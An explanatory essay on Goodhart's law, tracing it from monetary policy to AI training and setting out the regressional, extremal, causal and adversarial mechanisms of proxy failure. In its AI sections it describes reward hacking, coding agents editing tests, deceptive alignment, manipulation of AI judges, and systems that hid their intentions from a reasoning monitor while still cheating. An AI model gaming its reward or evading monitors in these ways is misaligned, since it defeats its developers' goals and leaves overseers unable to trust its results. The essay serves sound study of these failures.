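# Goodhart's law in AI and security: how optimising a measure fails, and who bears the harm

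## Measures, goals and the origin of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. The name comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who noticed the pattern in monetary policy in the 1970s. Others have since found it in schools, hospitals and police forces. It matters for AI because developers build AI systems largely by optimising them for a number, such as a reward or a test score.

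*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes an everyday case from a classroom. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, so the number of questions helps the teacher see who is following the lesson. Then the teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on that number. Students now ask questions whether or not they want the answers, some of the questions waste everybody's time, and the class may end up learning less than before. The teacher can still count questions as accurately as before, but students now have a different reason for asking them.

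### Goodhart and the money supply

Goodhart's own case came from monetary policy and arguably involved no cheating. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation. They could not set it directly, so they hoped to steer a monetary aggregate, a total of certain kinds of money such as cash plus bank deposits. This works only if the amount of money people hold moves predictably with incomes and interest rates. The Bank of England asked Goodhart, who had joined it in 1968, to find out whether it did. His results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship in Britain, both for a narrow aggregate called M1 and for a broad one called £M3, which also counted interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge.

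Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalled that the Bank used his equation as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since if the demand for money responded reliably to interest rates, interest rates alone could keep it in check. Under the new regime, which began in 1971, banks were free to compete for deposits. They offered such good rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it straight back. £M3 grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could account for, and the equation failed within a couple of years of its publication. Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), the reprint of his original paper on the episode.

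The equation for M1 held up in the same country over the same years. Similar equations performed poorly in most other developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in whichever aggregate the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart made a joke of this at a conference in Sydney in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces his original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his 1997 memoir, Goodhart dropped the "tend to" and wrote that when a government relies on a regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse".

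The contrast between M1 and £M3 is some evidence for the law, because both went through the same boom. But critics at the time blamed loose monetary policy for the surge in £M3, and luck may explain part of the international pattern. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account evidently by Goodhart and reposted by a central-banking blog, reports that each country had picked the aggregate with the steadiest record so far. The steadiest of several records usually owes something to luck, so the chosen aggregates would probably have become somewhat less steady even if nobody had tried to control them. The same account describes the law as a throwaway line based on only limited observation.

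Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. The correlation depends on customs that people would have no reason to keep under the policy.

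### Campbell, Lucas and Strathern

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, had separately reached a similar idea. Versions of it date from 1969, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that he arguably came first. Under Campbell's law, the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and its use will also "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

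The second half goes beyond anything in Goodhart, as Campbell's police example shows. Some American police departments faced public pressure over their clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that they solved. One response was to leave complaints unrecorded until they were solved, which made the statistic unreliable. Another did more damage because it changed how the police and courts treated people. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The more he confessed to, the better his bargain, so some men probably confessed to crimes they had not committed.

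Campbell also described a case from education that resembles modern stories about AI. Private contractors in Texarkana taught children who had fallen behind, for fees that depended on each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. When this came out, they replied that raising scores on that test was the goal everyone had agreed on. Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but he offered one comparison with a rough control. People in the Chicago area trusted census figures more than vote counts, even though voting had far stricter safeguards. He thought they were right to, because until recently nobody's job or money had depended on the census.

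The American economist Robert Lucas supplied the theory in 1976. He argued that people choose how to behave in light of the policy in force, so an equation estimated under one policy will not reliably predict what happens under another. Steele noted that this "Lucas critique" is less pessimistic than Goodhart's law because forecasters can build people's likely reactions to a policy into their models.

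The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her essay on the spread of audit in British universities, and restates a line from Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability the year before. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more that students and universities come to expect one, the less anyone can learn from it about an individual student, even if the marking is honest.

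The four claims describe the failure differently. Goodhart describes the breakdown of a statistical relationship that a government wants to rely on. Campbell adds human motives and damage to the institution, Lucas explains the breakdown through people's expectations, and Strathern drops the statistics and generalises to any measure. Hers is the most memorable version and, taken literally, the least accurate. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on waiting-time targets in New Zealand's emergency departments, notes that the studies which found perverse effects from such targets also found real improvements. It also distinguishes the measure from the target more clearly than Strathern's sentence does. A hospital needs to know how long patients wait to run the department safely. The target is a constraint imposed from outside, using that measure, to promote an aim. Here the aim was to prevent inappropriately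 long waits, not to make every patient wait exactly six hours.

### True goal, proxy and optimisation pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant complain that writers have stretched "Goodhart's law" until its meaning is ambiguous. A few definitions help.

The **true goal**, V, is what the designers or overseers of a system want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The **proxy**, U, is the measurable quantity that somebody optimises in its place. In the classroom, V is learning and U is the number of questions. Both are functions of the state of the world. For any possible state *s*, V(*s*) is how good that state is by the overseers' standards, and U(*s*) is its score on the proxy. V may not be admirable or take account of everyone the system affects, so whether U tracks V is a separate question from whether V is the right thing to want.

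*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives two practical reasons for not measuring V itself. First, people often have to decide before the relevant facts exist. A journal, for example, can't know whether a study will replicate before accepting it. Second, the resources for measuring are limited, so a test can have only so many items and a paper only so many reviewers.

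**Optimisation pressure** is how strongly somebody selects or changes options to raise U. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, a regulator who cannot act on V directly sets a threshold *c* and permits only states where U(*s*) ≥ *c*. Raising *c* increases the pressure, as does picking the best of a thousand candidates instead of the best of ten, or training an AI system for longer on the same reward. The pressure can also come from people who did not choose the measure. *Proxyeconomics* argues that in a competition, any measure that determines who wins becomes a target for the competitors, even if nobody announced it as one.

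**Proxy failure** occurs when optimising U stops improving V or starts to make it worse. Under light optimisation, U and V often rise together, which is why people use proxies. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can cause proxy failure, some of which require no bad faith.

### How developers optimise an AI system

A modern AI system is a neural network, a large mathematical function with up to billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by picking something to measure and running a procedure that nudges the numbers in whatever direction improves the measurement.

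In reinforcement learning, the system (the "agent") takes actions and receives a number called the reward. Its behaviour at any point is its policy: a probability for each action it could take in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ],

where *r*₁ is the reward at the first step and so on up to the last. In practice the agent tries things, and after each batch of attempts the procedure makes the actions that led to high reward more likely and the others less likely. Everything that the designers want from the training has to get in through *r*. If two courses of action earn the same reward, the procedure has no reason to prefer the one that the designers had in mind.

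The standard historical example is an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would match the aim closely enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players did.

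People call this **reward hacking**, which means that an AI system earns reward without doing the task as intended. "Specification gaming" means nearly the same thing. A system games a specification when it satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what its author meant by it. The term also covers systems that learn without rewards, such as programs produced by simulated evolution. Both are kinds of proxy failure, a broader category that also includes the collapse of the £M3 equation, though it would be strange to call that hacking. Reward hacking also has formal definitions, which allow proofs about when it can occur. None of these terms implies that the system knows its designers would dislike what it is doing, and the boat agent, for example, had no concept of a race.

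A game at least comes with a score. For a task like "answer this question helpfully" there isn't one, so developers train a second network to supply it. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better, and collect many thousands of such choices. The **reward model** then learns to give each answer a number *r*, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer people will pick. A common formula is

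P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Equal numbers give even odds, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Once the reward model predicts human choices well, developers use its output as the reward and optimise the original system against it. This creates two proxies in a row. Human judgement stands in for V, though a hurried judge may well prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The reward model stands in for human judgement, but it was trained only on the kinds of answers that people compared. Under enough optimisation pressure, the system may start to produce kinds of answers that nobody compared.

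For tasks with checkable results, developers can replace human judges with a **scorer**, a program or model that decides whether a task counts as done. In mathematics, the scorer may compare the final answer with a stored one. In programming, it usually runs unit tests, which feed chosen inputs to the code and check the outputs. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the tests try three particular lists. A program that sorts any list will pass, but so will one that recognises those three lists and prints memorised answers. This is the Texarkana problem again, except that a training run may make millions of attempts and will reinforce whatever passes.

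### What proxy failure is not

Many problems with measures and AI systems have little to do with optimisation pressure, and it helps to distinguish them from those that do because the remedies differ.

Some measures are poor before anyone optimises them. Nutrition researchers often rely on people's own reports of what they eat, which are cheap to collect and, as Manheim notes, inaccurate. The errors don't depend on any incentive, and the remedy is to measure something better, such as actual food intake. Other measures become unreliable once people are rewarded for them. The University of Bonn (2023) gives the historical example of colonial Hanoi, where the French government paid for each rat's tail that people handed in. Soon tailless rats were running about the city, presumably because catchers had let them go to breed, and some people set up rat farms. A tail had been reasonable evidence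 of a dead rat until the bounty gave people a motive to cut tails off live ones.

Ordinary error is also different from proxy failure. A coding system that misunderstands a problem and writes a program that fails the tests does badly on both U and V, and more training against the same tests may well fix it. In a proxy failure, U looks good, often very good, and more training of the same kind makes things worse. Noise in the scorer is a borderline case. A test that occasionally passes a broken program by accident does little harm when there are few candidates, but picking the top scorer out of thousands partly selects for accidental passes.

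The hardest case to separate from Goodhart's law is **goal misgeneralisation**, in which a system trains on a correct reward and still learns the wrong goal. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent on a simple video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. They rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do. When they later moved the coin, the agent often ran straight past it to the right-hand end. Going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the reward could not determine which goal the agent learned. The designers' measure was sound and would have registered the failure, since an agent that misses the coin scores nothing, though one could say that the agent had learned a proxy of its own. In the boat race, by contrast, the measure itself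 was faulty, because the boat scored higher by circling in its lagoon than people did by finishing the race.

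## Four mechanisms by which a proxy fails

In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that people were using the name "Goodhart's law" for at least four different mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. His 2018 paper with David Manheim kept the four and subdivided some of them.

Suppose a software company gives every applicant a timed programming test and hires whoever scores highest. V is how good the applicant would be at the job, and U is the test score. The test is sensible, because people who scored well in the past mostly turned out to be good programmers. It can still fail in four ways, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

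### Regressional: selecting for luck

Even an honest test makes errors. One applicant slept badly, and another happened to solve a similar problem last week. So write the score as

U = V + X,

where X is the error, which averages zero and has nothing to do with V. A company that picks people with high U gets people with high V, but it also gets people with high X. Manheim and Garrabrant define the regressional kind in just this way: whoever selects for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal.

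The size of the effect is easy to work out if V and X both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ability and luck then contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average they contribute equally to any particular score:

E[V | U = *u*] = *u*/2.

An applicant who scores 3 probably has an ability of about 1.5, give or take 0.7.

Now suppose 100 people apply. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. Scores are more spread out than abilities (their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41), so the top score averages about 3.5. Half of that is luck, so the winner's expected ability is about 1.8. The expected ability would be about 2.5 if the company could see V directly, and 0 if it hired at random.

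So the test is well worth using, but anyone who takes the winning score at face value will expect an ability of 3.5 and get 1.8. More applicants lead to a better hire, but also to a larger gap between the winner's score and ability. With 1,000 applicants, the top score averages about 4.6 and the winner's ability about 2.3.

AI developers face the same problem when they train a hundred versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest on a fixed set of questions. Part of its lead is luck with those particular questions, so its score overstates its ability. The usual precaution is to test the winner again on fresh questions, where that luck doesn't carry over. The company could likewise retest the person it hired, and a second, equally good test would give a score of about 1.8 on average.

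The error can arise even when the proxy is measured perfectly. MIRI's *New paper*, a 2018 summary of the classification, uses height as a proxy for skill at basketball. Height helps, but the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m) tall, and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good. In this example, X is everything besides height that makes a good player.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but the company can reduce it by giving everyone two tests with independent errors and averaging the scores. This halves the variance of the error and raises the winner's expected ability from about 1.8 to about 2.0.

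The company can also correct for the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, recommends replacing the raw score with a Bayesian estimate, the best guess about V given the score and what was already known about applicants in general. In the simple case above, this halves every score. The company stops being disappointed, but it hires the same person because the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose Ann scores 3 on the usual test, and Bob scores 2.5 on a longer test whose error has a quarter of the variance. The estimates are 1.5 for Ann and 2.0 for Bob, so the company should hire Bob. *Embedded Agency* gives a more extreme case in which the error is always exactly +10 or −10. Choosing by raw score would limit the company to the lucky half of the applicants. The Bayesian estimate almost completely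 removes the error, because a score of 11 almost certainly comes from an ability of 1 and good luck.

This remedy is often too hard to calculate, and its answer is only as good as its assumptions. If the company assumes bell-shaped errors when a few applicants have seen the questions, it will still trust those applicants' scores too much.

### Extremal: leaving the range of the evidence

Suppose the company now opens its test to the whole world and hires the top scorers from a million people. They may be unlike anybody it has hired before. Perhaps they solve timed puzzles for fun and have never maintained a large program that other people wrote. The company has no evidence about what scores this high mean, even though nobody cheated and the test is no noisier than it was.

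In the extremal kind, selection for U reaches states in which the old relation between U and V no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways for this to happen. In what they call model insufficiency, somebody has fitted a simple formula to a limited range of cases, and the simplification matters outside that range. Let *s* be something the optimiser can increase, and suppose that

U(*s*) = *s* and V(*s*) = *s* − *s*²/20.

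If all the evidence comes from values of *s* between 0 and 2, U and V never differ by more than a tenth of U, and a straight line looks like an adequate description. But V peaks at 5 when *s* = 10, falls back to 0 at *s* = 20, and is negative after that. An optimiser that keeps raising *s* therefore does good at first, then undoes all of it, and then does harm, while U rises steadily throughout.

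The other way is a change of regime, in which the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some point, so even a perfect fit to ordinary cases doesn't help predict extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument for measuring wind speed that reads too low in winds above its design range. MIRI's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m). Height predicts basketball skill fairly well among ordinary people, but Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Hardly anyone is that tall, so cases like his barely affect the overall correlation between height and skill, which is why a strong correlation in ordinary data is weak evidence about the extremes.

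Training can quickly push a language model's behaviour to an extreme. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a legal-reasoning model against a proxy based on surface features of its answers, mostly their length. The answers grew by 87 words on average and clustered at the maximum length the set-up allowed. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03. By then, the limit determined how long the answers were, and any relation length had once had to quality no longer mattered.

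*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Vika, 2019) also puts the *CoastRunners* boat in this category. Finishing the race was a local maximum of the game's score because small departures from a good race lose points. The global maximum, the highest-scoring of all possible courses of action, was circling in the lagoon, far from anything people normally do in the game.

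The remedy is to optimise less hard, or at least to check the results before going further. One version, quantilisation, picks at random from the better options in a trusted set instead of taking the highest-scoring one. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (Manheim, 2018) recommends moving slowly and checking the results by outside means, especially when the optimiser is about to leave the region the data came from. For the company, that might mean giving its record scorers a month's trial before hiring a hundred more like them.

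Extremal failures are harder to predict than regressional ones. A company can measure the noise in its test with ordinary applicants, but weak optimisation may give no sign of what strong optimisation will find. In principle the Bayesian remedy works here too, since a good enough estimate would allow for the chance that extreme cases are different. *Embedded Agency* doubts that this would work in practice, because the estimate would have to judge proposals that an optimiser had already selected for scoring well on that same estimate, and nobody would trust a human's judgement under those conditions.

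### Causal: acting on the wrong variable

So far the company has only chosen among applicants. Suppose it also wants to improve the programmers it already has. Good programmers get high scores, so it spends a month drilling its staff on test problems. Their scores go up, but their work doesn't improve.

The drilling fails because the correlation between U and V came from V causing U. A causal graph makes this plain. In such a graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. Here one arrow runs from skill to score and another runs from drilling to score:

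V → U ← drilling.

No arrow in the causal graph leads from the score or from drilling to V, so changing either leaves V unchanged. The causal kind covers all cases in which someone's intervention breaks the relation between U and V. Manheim and Garrabrant sort these cases by where in the graph the intervention happens.

The crudest case is to set U directly, as when a teacher who wants better results changes the grades. They call this metric manipulation. In another case there is a step in between:

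V → Z → U.

Skilled programmers tend to know the standard tricks (Z), and knowing them raises the score (U). If the company makes everyone memorise the tricks, scores rise but programming skill (V) doesn't change.

The remaining case is less obvious, because V does improve. Suppose that experience, Z, makes people better both at the test and at the job:

U ← Z → V.

The company gives everybody more experience, Z, and both U and V go up, but the measure gets worse. Suppose U and V each equal Z plus some independent noise, and Z and the two noise terms have the same variance. The correlation between U and V is 0.5. Once the company has brought everyone to the same level of Z, only the noise varies and the correlation is zero. The staff have improved, but the company can no longer use the test to decide which of them to promote, and further efforts that rely on it may fail.

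A causal failure is easy to recognise because it disappears if one selects on the proxy instead of intervening on it. A company that hires people with high scores does get better programmers, even though the scores don't make anyone better at programming. Likewise, someone who wants to be in a rainy place can look for people with umbrellas. *Embedded Agency* describes the mistake of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

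This can happen even when no one is mistaken about the causes. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one place would slow the wind there and make the model inaccurate.

In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) tested whether AI systems make the umbrella mistake, using a small simulated world in which a dog in Scotland decides when to go for a walk. The dog gets a reward of 8 for going out in the sun without a coat and 4 for going out in the rain with one. It loses 8 for wearing the wrong thing and 1 for each step it spends indoors. It can't observe the air pressure, but it has a barometer that is right 90 per cent of the time, and high pressure brings sun 90 per cent of the time. The barometer also has a button that makes it read "high" whatever the pressure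 is.

After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 82 per cent, so going out without a coat earns 5.12 on average. After a button press, the chance is only 50 per cent, and the same walk earns nothing on average. The best plan is to leave the button alone and wait for a genuine high reading.

Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each. A2C found the best plan in all ten runs and earned 4.15 on average. DQN learned in all ten runs to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat, and it earned 2.05. When Ashton gave DQN the pressure itself, it never made this mistake.

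Ashton thinks this is probably because DQN learns from a memory of past experiences that mixes real high readings with faked ones and doesn't record which were which, whereas A2C learns only from what it is currently doing. This is a toy problem, and Ashton used default settings and small networks that kept no record of the button, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems. But it does separate causal failure from reward hacking, because the reward correctly depended on the weather, not the barometer. DQN earned less than half as much reward as A2C because it had come to rely on the barometer, a proxy, during training.

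In other cases the agent interferes with the reward. Vika describes a simulated environment in which an agent should deliver diamonds to a goal area, but can also alter the reward function so that it gives reward for rocks. The graph is the same as for the drilled programmers. The number of diamonds and the setting of the reward function both affect the reward, and the agent changes the setting.

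One remedy is to find out what causes what before acting. The company could drill a randomly chosen half of its staff and compare everyone's work three months later. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that this gets much harder in complicated systems, so much so that causal mistakes are the hardest of the first three kinds to avoid. Causes interact, so testing each one separately may mislead, and even ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. Caution helps less than it does with extremal failures, because a modest action based on a wrong causal model can still do damage. Manheim's example is a campaign against birds that eat crops, which goes wrong because the birds also eat other pests. Telling an AI system to keep its impact small would not reliably help either, since the system would predict its impact with the same wrong model.

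Manheim also expected such mistakes to appear mostly after deployment, because test environments tend to have simple, well-specified causes. Ashton's result two years later suggests that a test can catch some of them if someone anticipates the mistake and designs the test to provoke it.

### Adversarial: another agent exploits the proxy

Some applicants buy a leaked copy of the questions to get the job. On a causal graph this looks the same as the company drilling its own staff, because in both cases something other than skill raises the score, but the cases differ in who raises it and why.

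The other three kinds of failure can occur without anyone responding to the test. For example, people don't grow taller because a coach selects for height. The company could in principle predict these failures from facts about scores, abilities and its own actions. Only the adversarial kind requires a second agent, with its own goal (call it W) and some idea of how the company decides. To predict this kind of failure, the company must also know what that agent wants and what it can do. If the company changes its test, the agent will change its behaviour too, so past data about the test's errors may be useless.

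Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a "cobra effect", in which the regulator's incentive gives the other agent a motive to game the measure, from adversarial misalignment, in which the agent already has its own goal and knows which measure the regulator will use. The cobra effect is named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty, much as others farmed rats in Hanoi.

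The second situation allows a cleverer kind of exploitation than simple cheating. Suppose a rival firm wants people who are loyal to it inside the company. As before, U = V + X, but let X now be a knack for this company's puzzles, either +1 or −1, and let W be loyalty to the rival, also +1 or −1. The rival can't decide whom the company hires, but it can teach the puzzles to people who are loyal to it and make sure that nobody else learns them, so that X and W always have the same sign. This doesn't increase the number of loyal applicants, but when the company selects for high U, it favours applicants with X = +1, all of whom are now loyal to the rival.

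In AI, the second agent may be the system that developers are optimising. Suppose a system has a goal that its developers don't share, and understands that they will deploy it only if it behaves well in tests. It then has a reason to behave well in tests, so its good results are weak evidence of what it will do afterwards. Vika calls this by its common name, "deceptive alignment", and classifies it as adversarial. *Embedded Agency* explains how it could happen without anyone intending it. Training is a search through a huge space of possible programs, and a rich enough space is bound to contain some that pursue adversarial strategies. Such programs might score as well as any others and would have no reason to manipulate anything until the tests were over.

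*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of optimising against a reward model, left out the adversarial mechanism on the grounds that the models involved were not capable enough for it. That judgement applied to the models of 2022, and the paper warned that its results might stop holding once models became more capable.

The traditional remedy against human adversaries is to keep the measure secret. A company can write new questions every month, for example, so that job applicants can't rehearse them. Secrecy is less useful against an opponent who can work out the measure by watching who gets hired. Manheim and Garrabrant's paper proposes no general remedy for adversarial failures. Failures that involve several agents at once have a separate classification.

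*Embedded Agency* gives a rough order in which these failures tend to appear as optimisation gets stronger: regressional first, then causal, then extremal and finally adversarial. If that is right, fixing every problem seen so far teaches a developer little about the problems that stronger optimisation would bring.

### Objections to the classification

One objection is that the regressional kind isn't Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses, and Strathern about a measure that stops being good. Neither happens in the example of the 100 applicants. An applicant who scores 4 is still expected to be half a point better than one who scores 3, the same difference as anywhere else on the scale. The test was imperfect from the start, so imperfect results were to be expected.

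For errors that follow a bell curve, this objection seems mostly right. The correlation does weaken under selection, as Manheim and Garrabrant could answer. In the example, the correlation between score and ability is 0.71 among all applicants but 0.38 among the top tenth by score. But this happens because the top tenth all have similar scores, and a correlation looks weaker over a narrower range. The relation E[V | U = *u*] = *u*/2 still holds among them. Under the definition in Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a Goodhart failure has occurred only if, on learning how things turned out, we see that we should have acted differently. Simple additive noise is a mild problem by that standard, because it usually doesn't change which action was best. It also doesn't count as proxy failure in the sense defined earlier, since V keeps rising with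 U.

A better reason to keep the regressional kind on the list is that its effect depends heavily on the shape of the error, which the equation U = V + X does not specify. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but a strong one when very large errors are common enough. In the strong case, V falls as scores rise at the top of the range. The same equation therefore covers both a harmless disappointment and a real failure, and someone looking at ordinary scores may not be able to tell which to expect.

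Another objection is that "adversarial" is too broad. It groups together an applicant who lies, a farmer who breeds rats, a manager who inflates quarterly earnings and an AI system that deceives its developers. These cases need quite different responses. Distinguishing cobra effects from misalignment partly answers the objection, but both categories are still very broad.

A related complaint is that the fourth category is defined in terms of goals and knowledge, while the first three are defined in terms of statistics and causal graphs. This makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) similarly credits Manheim and Garrabrant with separating the cases but not with fully formalising the problem.

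This is a fair description, and Vika's account suggests how to handle it. An adversary can exploit any difference between U and V, so it can work through any of the other three mechanisms. An applicant with leaked questions uses the causal one. A rival who sends the company a few applicants with extreme scores uses the extremal one. It seems better to think of three ways in which U and V can differ, and to ask separately whether somebody is making them differ on purpose. The answer changes what one should do, because people, unlike noise, adapt when a company improves its test.

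The four mechanisms still overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that they often occur together. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a case that is hard to classify, in which people agree more with someone who has power. Some of them are deliberately deceiving the powerful person, which is adversarial. Others give way in arguments without hostile intent, and the essay's author had no idea how to classify them.

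The legal-reasoning model is another case that could fit two categories. Its answers ran into the length limit, which looks extremal. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses answer length to illustrate the causal kind. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Padding the model's early, short answers could help to separate the two. If padding never improves them, the failure is at least partly causal, and stopping the training earlier would only have limited the damage. If extra length does help up to a point, stopping at that point would have been the right remedy.

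## Other ways of classifying proxy failures

The four mechanisms describe how U and V diverge. Three other classifications each address a question that the mechanisms leave open: who else is optimising, which part of a training set-up the system exploits, and whether the same account covers markets and animals as well as machines.

Two cases help compare these classifications. In the first, a company trains a chatbot on ratings from people who slightly prefer answers that agree with them, and the chatbot learns to flatter. In the second, a coding agent has to make failing tests pass, and it edits the tests.

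### Who else is optimising

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the earlier classification to settings with several agents. It lists five ways that an agent that can do well in some circumstances may end up harming its own results because of what other agents do, even if nobody intends the harm.

In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not foresee. Suppose some fleets share a fish stock, each fleet *i* tries to raise its own catch *x*ᵢ, and *X* is the total catch. In Manheim's model, the true result for every fleet is

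G = *a* + *X* if *X* ≤ *T*, and G = *a* − *X* if *X* > *T*,

where *T* is the catch at which the stock collapses. Let *a* be 50 and *T* be 100. Three fleets that each catch 30 get a result of 140. If each catches 40, which no fleet could recognise as dangerous from its own nets, the result is −70. Something similar happened on Amazon, where two simple pricing programs reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

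In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals waste resources by competing. Scientists who would all benefit from one another's work may spend so much time applying for the same grants that the lost time outweighs the benefits of competing.

Adversarial optimisation requires an opponent who understands the victim's method better than the victim understands the opponent. Some electricity markets set prices with a known formula. The American energy company Enron legally exploited this by timing its equipment shutdowns for maintenance.

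Input spoofing and filtering means giving the victim false evidence or hiding true evidence from it. A seller can post fake reviews, or discourage unhappy customers from writing real ones.

In goal co-option, the opponent controls the computer system the victim runs on or relies on, and directly changes the victim's reward, data or output. For example, an attacker who alters a limited number of labels in a training set can badly damage the resulting classifier.

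Other agents change which remedies work. Manheim expects quantilisation, which picks at random from the better options, to keep an agent from overshooting by accident or exploiting others, but he doesn't expect it to protect the agent from becoming a victim of others. A buyer who picks at random from the ten best-reviewed products will still get a bad one if all ten are bad products whose seller faked the reviews.

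### What the system exploits

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on reward hacking and sorts the cases into four levels.

At the level of surface features, a system produces more of whatever tends to accompany high scores, such as length, neat formatting or a deferential tone. At the level of representations, it skips the work that the score should reflect, for example by guessing an answer and then writing a plausible derivation. At the level of the evaluator, it manipulates the judge, perhaps with text that leads an AI judge to approve an answer regardless of its quality. Much of the evidence for this comes from researchers who attacked AI judges, not from systems that learned to do so in training. At the level of the environment, it tampers with the tests, logs or sensors that the scorer relies on.

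Wang and colleagues think that systems move up these levels as they become more capable. This is doubtful as a general rule, because what a system can access may matter as much as how capable it is. Manheim's paper, which predates today's coding agents by years, cites a program that succeeded by deleting the file containing the target output.

The survey also offers an explanation, the "proxy compression hypothesis". What developers want from an answer depends on many features, *z*, such as truth, tone and safety. An evaluator reduces all of them to a score,

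*e* = C(*z*),

and C inevitably gives some very different answers the same score. If a grader checks only the final line of a proof, a valid proof and a fabricated one look identical. Optimisation then favours whichever high-scoring behaviour is cheapest to produce, which may well be the fabrication. Finally, developers repair the evaluator and train the system against it again, and the two adapt to each other. The hypothesis is that reward hacking comes from these three forces together: compression, strong optimisation and mutual adaptation.

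What would count against it? Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the "inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", and a single counterexample is enough to refute that if one takes it literally. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, provides one. Suppose there are two good things, *x* and *y*, neither of which can fall below 0, and limited resources mean that *x* + *y* can't exceed 5. Let

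V = *x* + 2*y* and U = *y*.

The proxy ignores *x*, but maximising the proxy puts everything into *y*, which gives V = 10, the highest value possible. Discarding information about *x* did no harm here because the best allocation puts nothing into *x*.

A weaker version of the hypothesis is more plausible and easier to test. It predicts that, under the same optimisation pressure, evaluators will be hacked less if they keep more of the relevant information. If keeping more information repeatedly failed to reduce hacking, there would be good reason to doubt the hypothesis.

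The results in the survey are mixed on this point. Reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests than those that score immediately, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers optimise against them. Combining several reward models substantially reduces overoptimisation, even though the result is still a single number. This suggests that much of the hacking exploits the quirks of individual reward models, not information that any single score would lose. Wang and colleagues could reply that they count a model's limited capacity as a cause of compression. That would make these results consistent with their hypothesis, but if every evaluator error counts as compression, it is hard to see what evidence could refute it.

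Mutual adaptation has the weakest support of the three forces. It can't be necessary for proxy failure, because systems also overoptimise against a reward model that never changes. It can even help, since retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, though by less each time. The best evidence that mutual adaptation contributes to proxy failure comes from an experiment in which researchers trained coding systems against a monitor that read their written reasoning. Some systems learned to keep their intentions out of the reasoning and continued to cheat.

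### What the failures have in common

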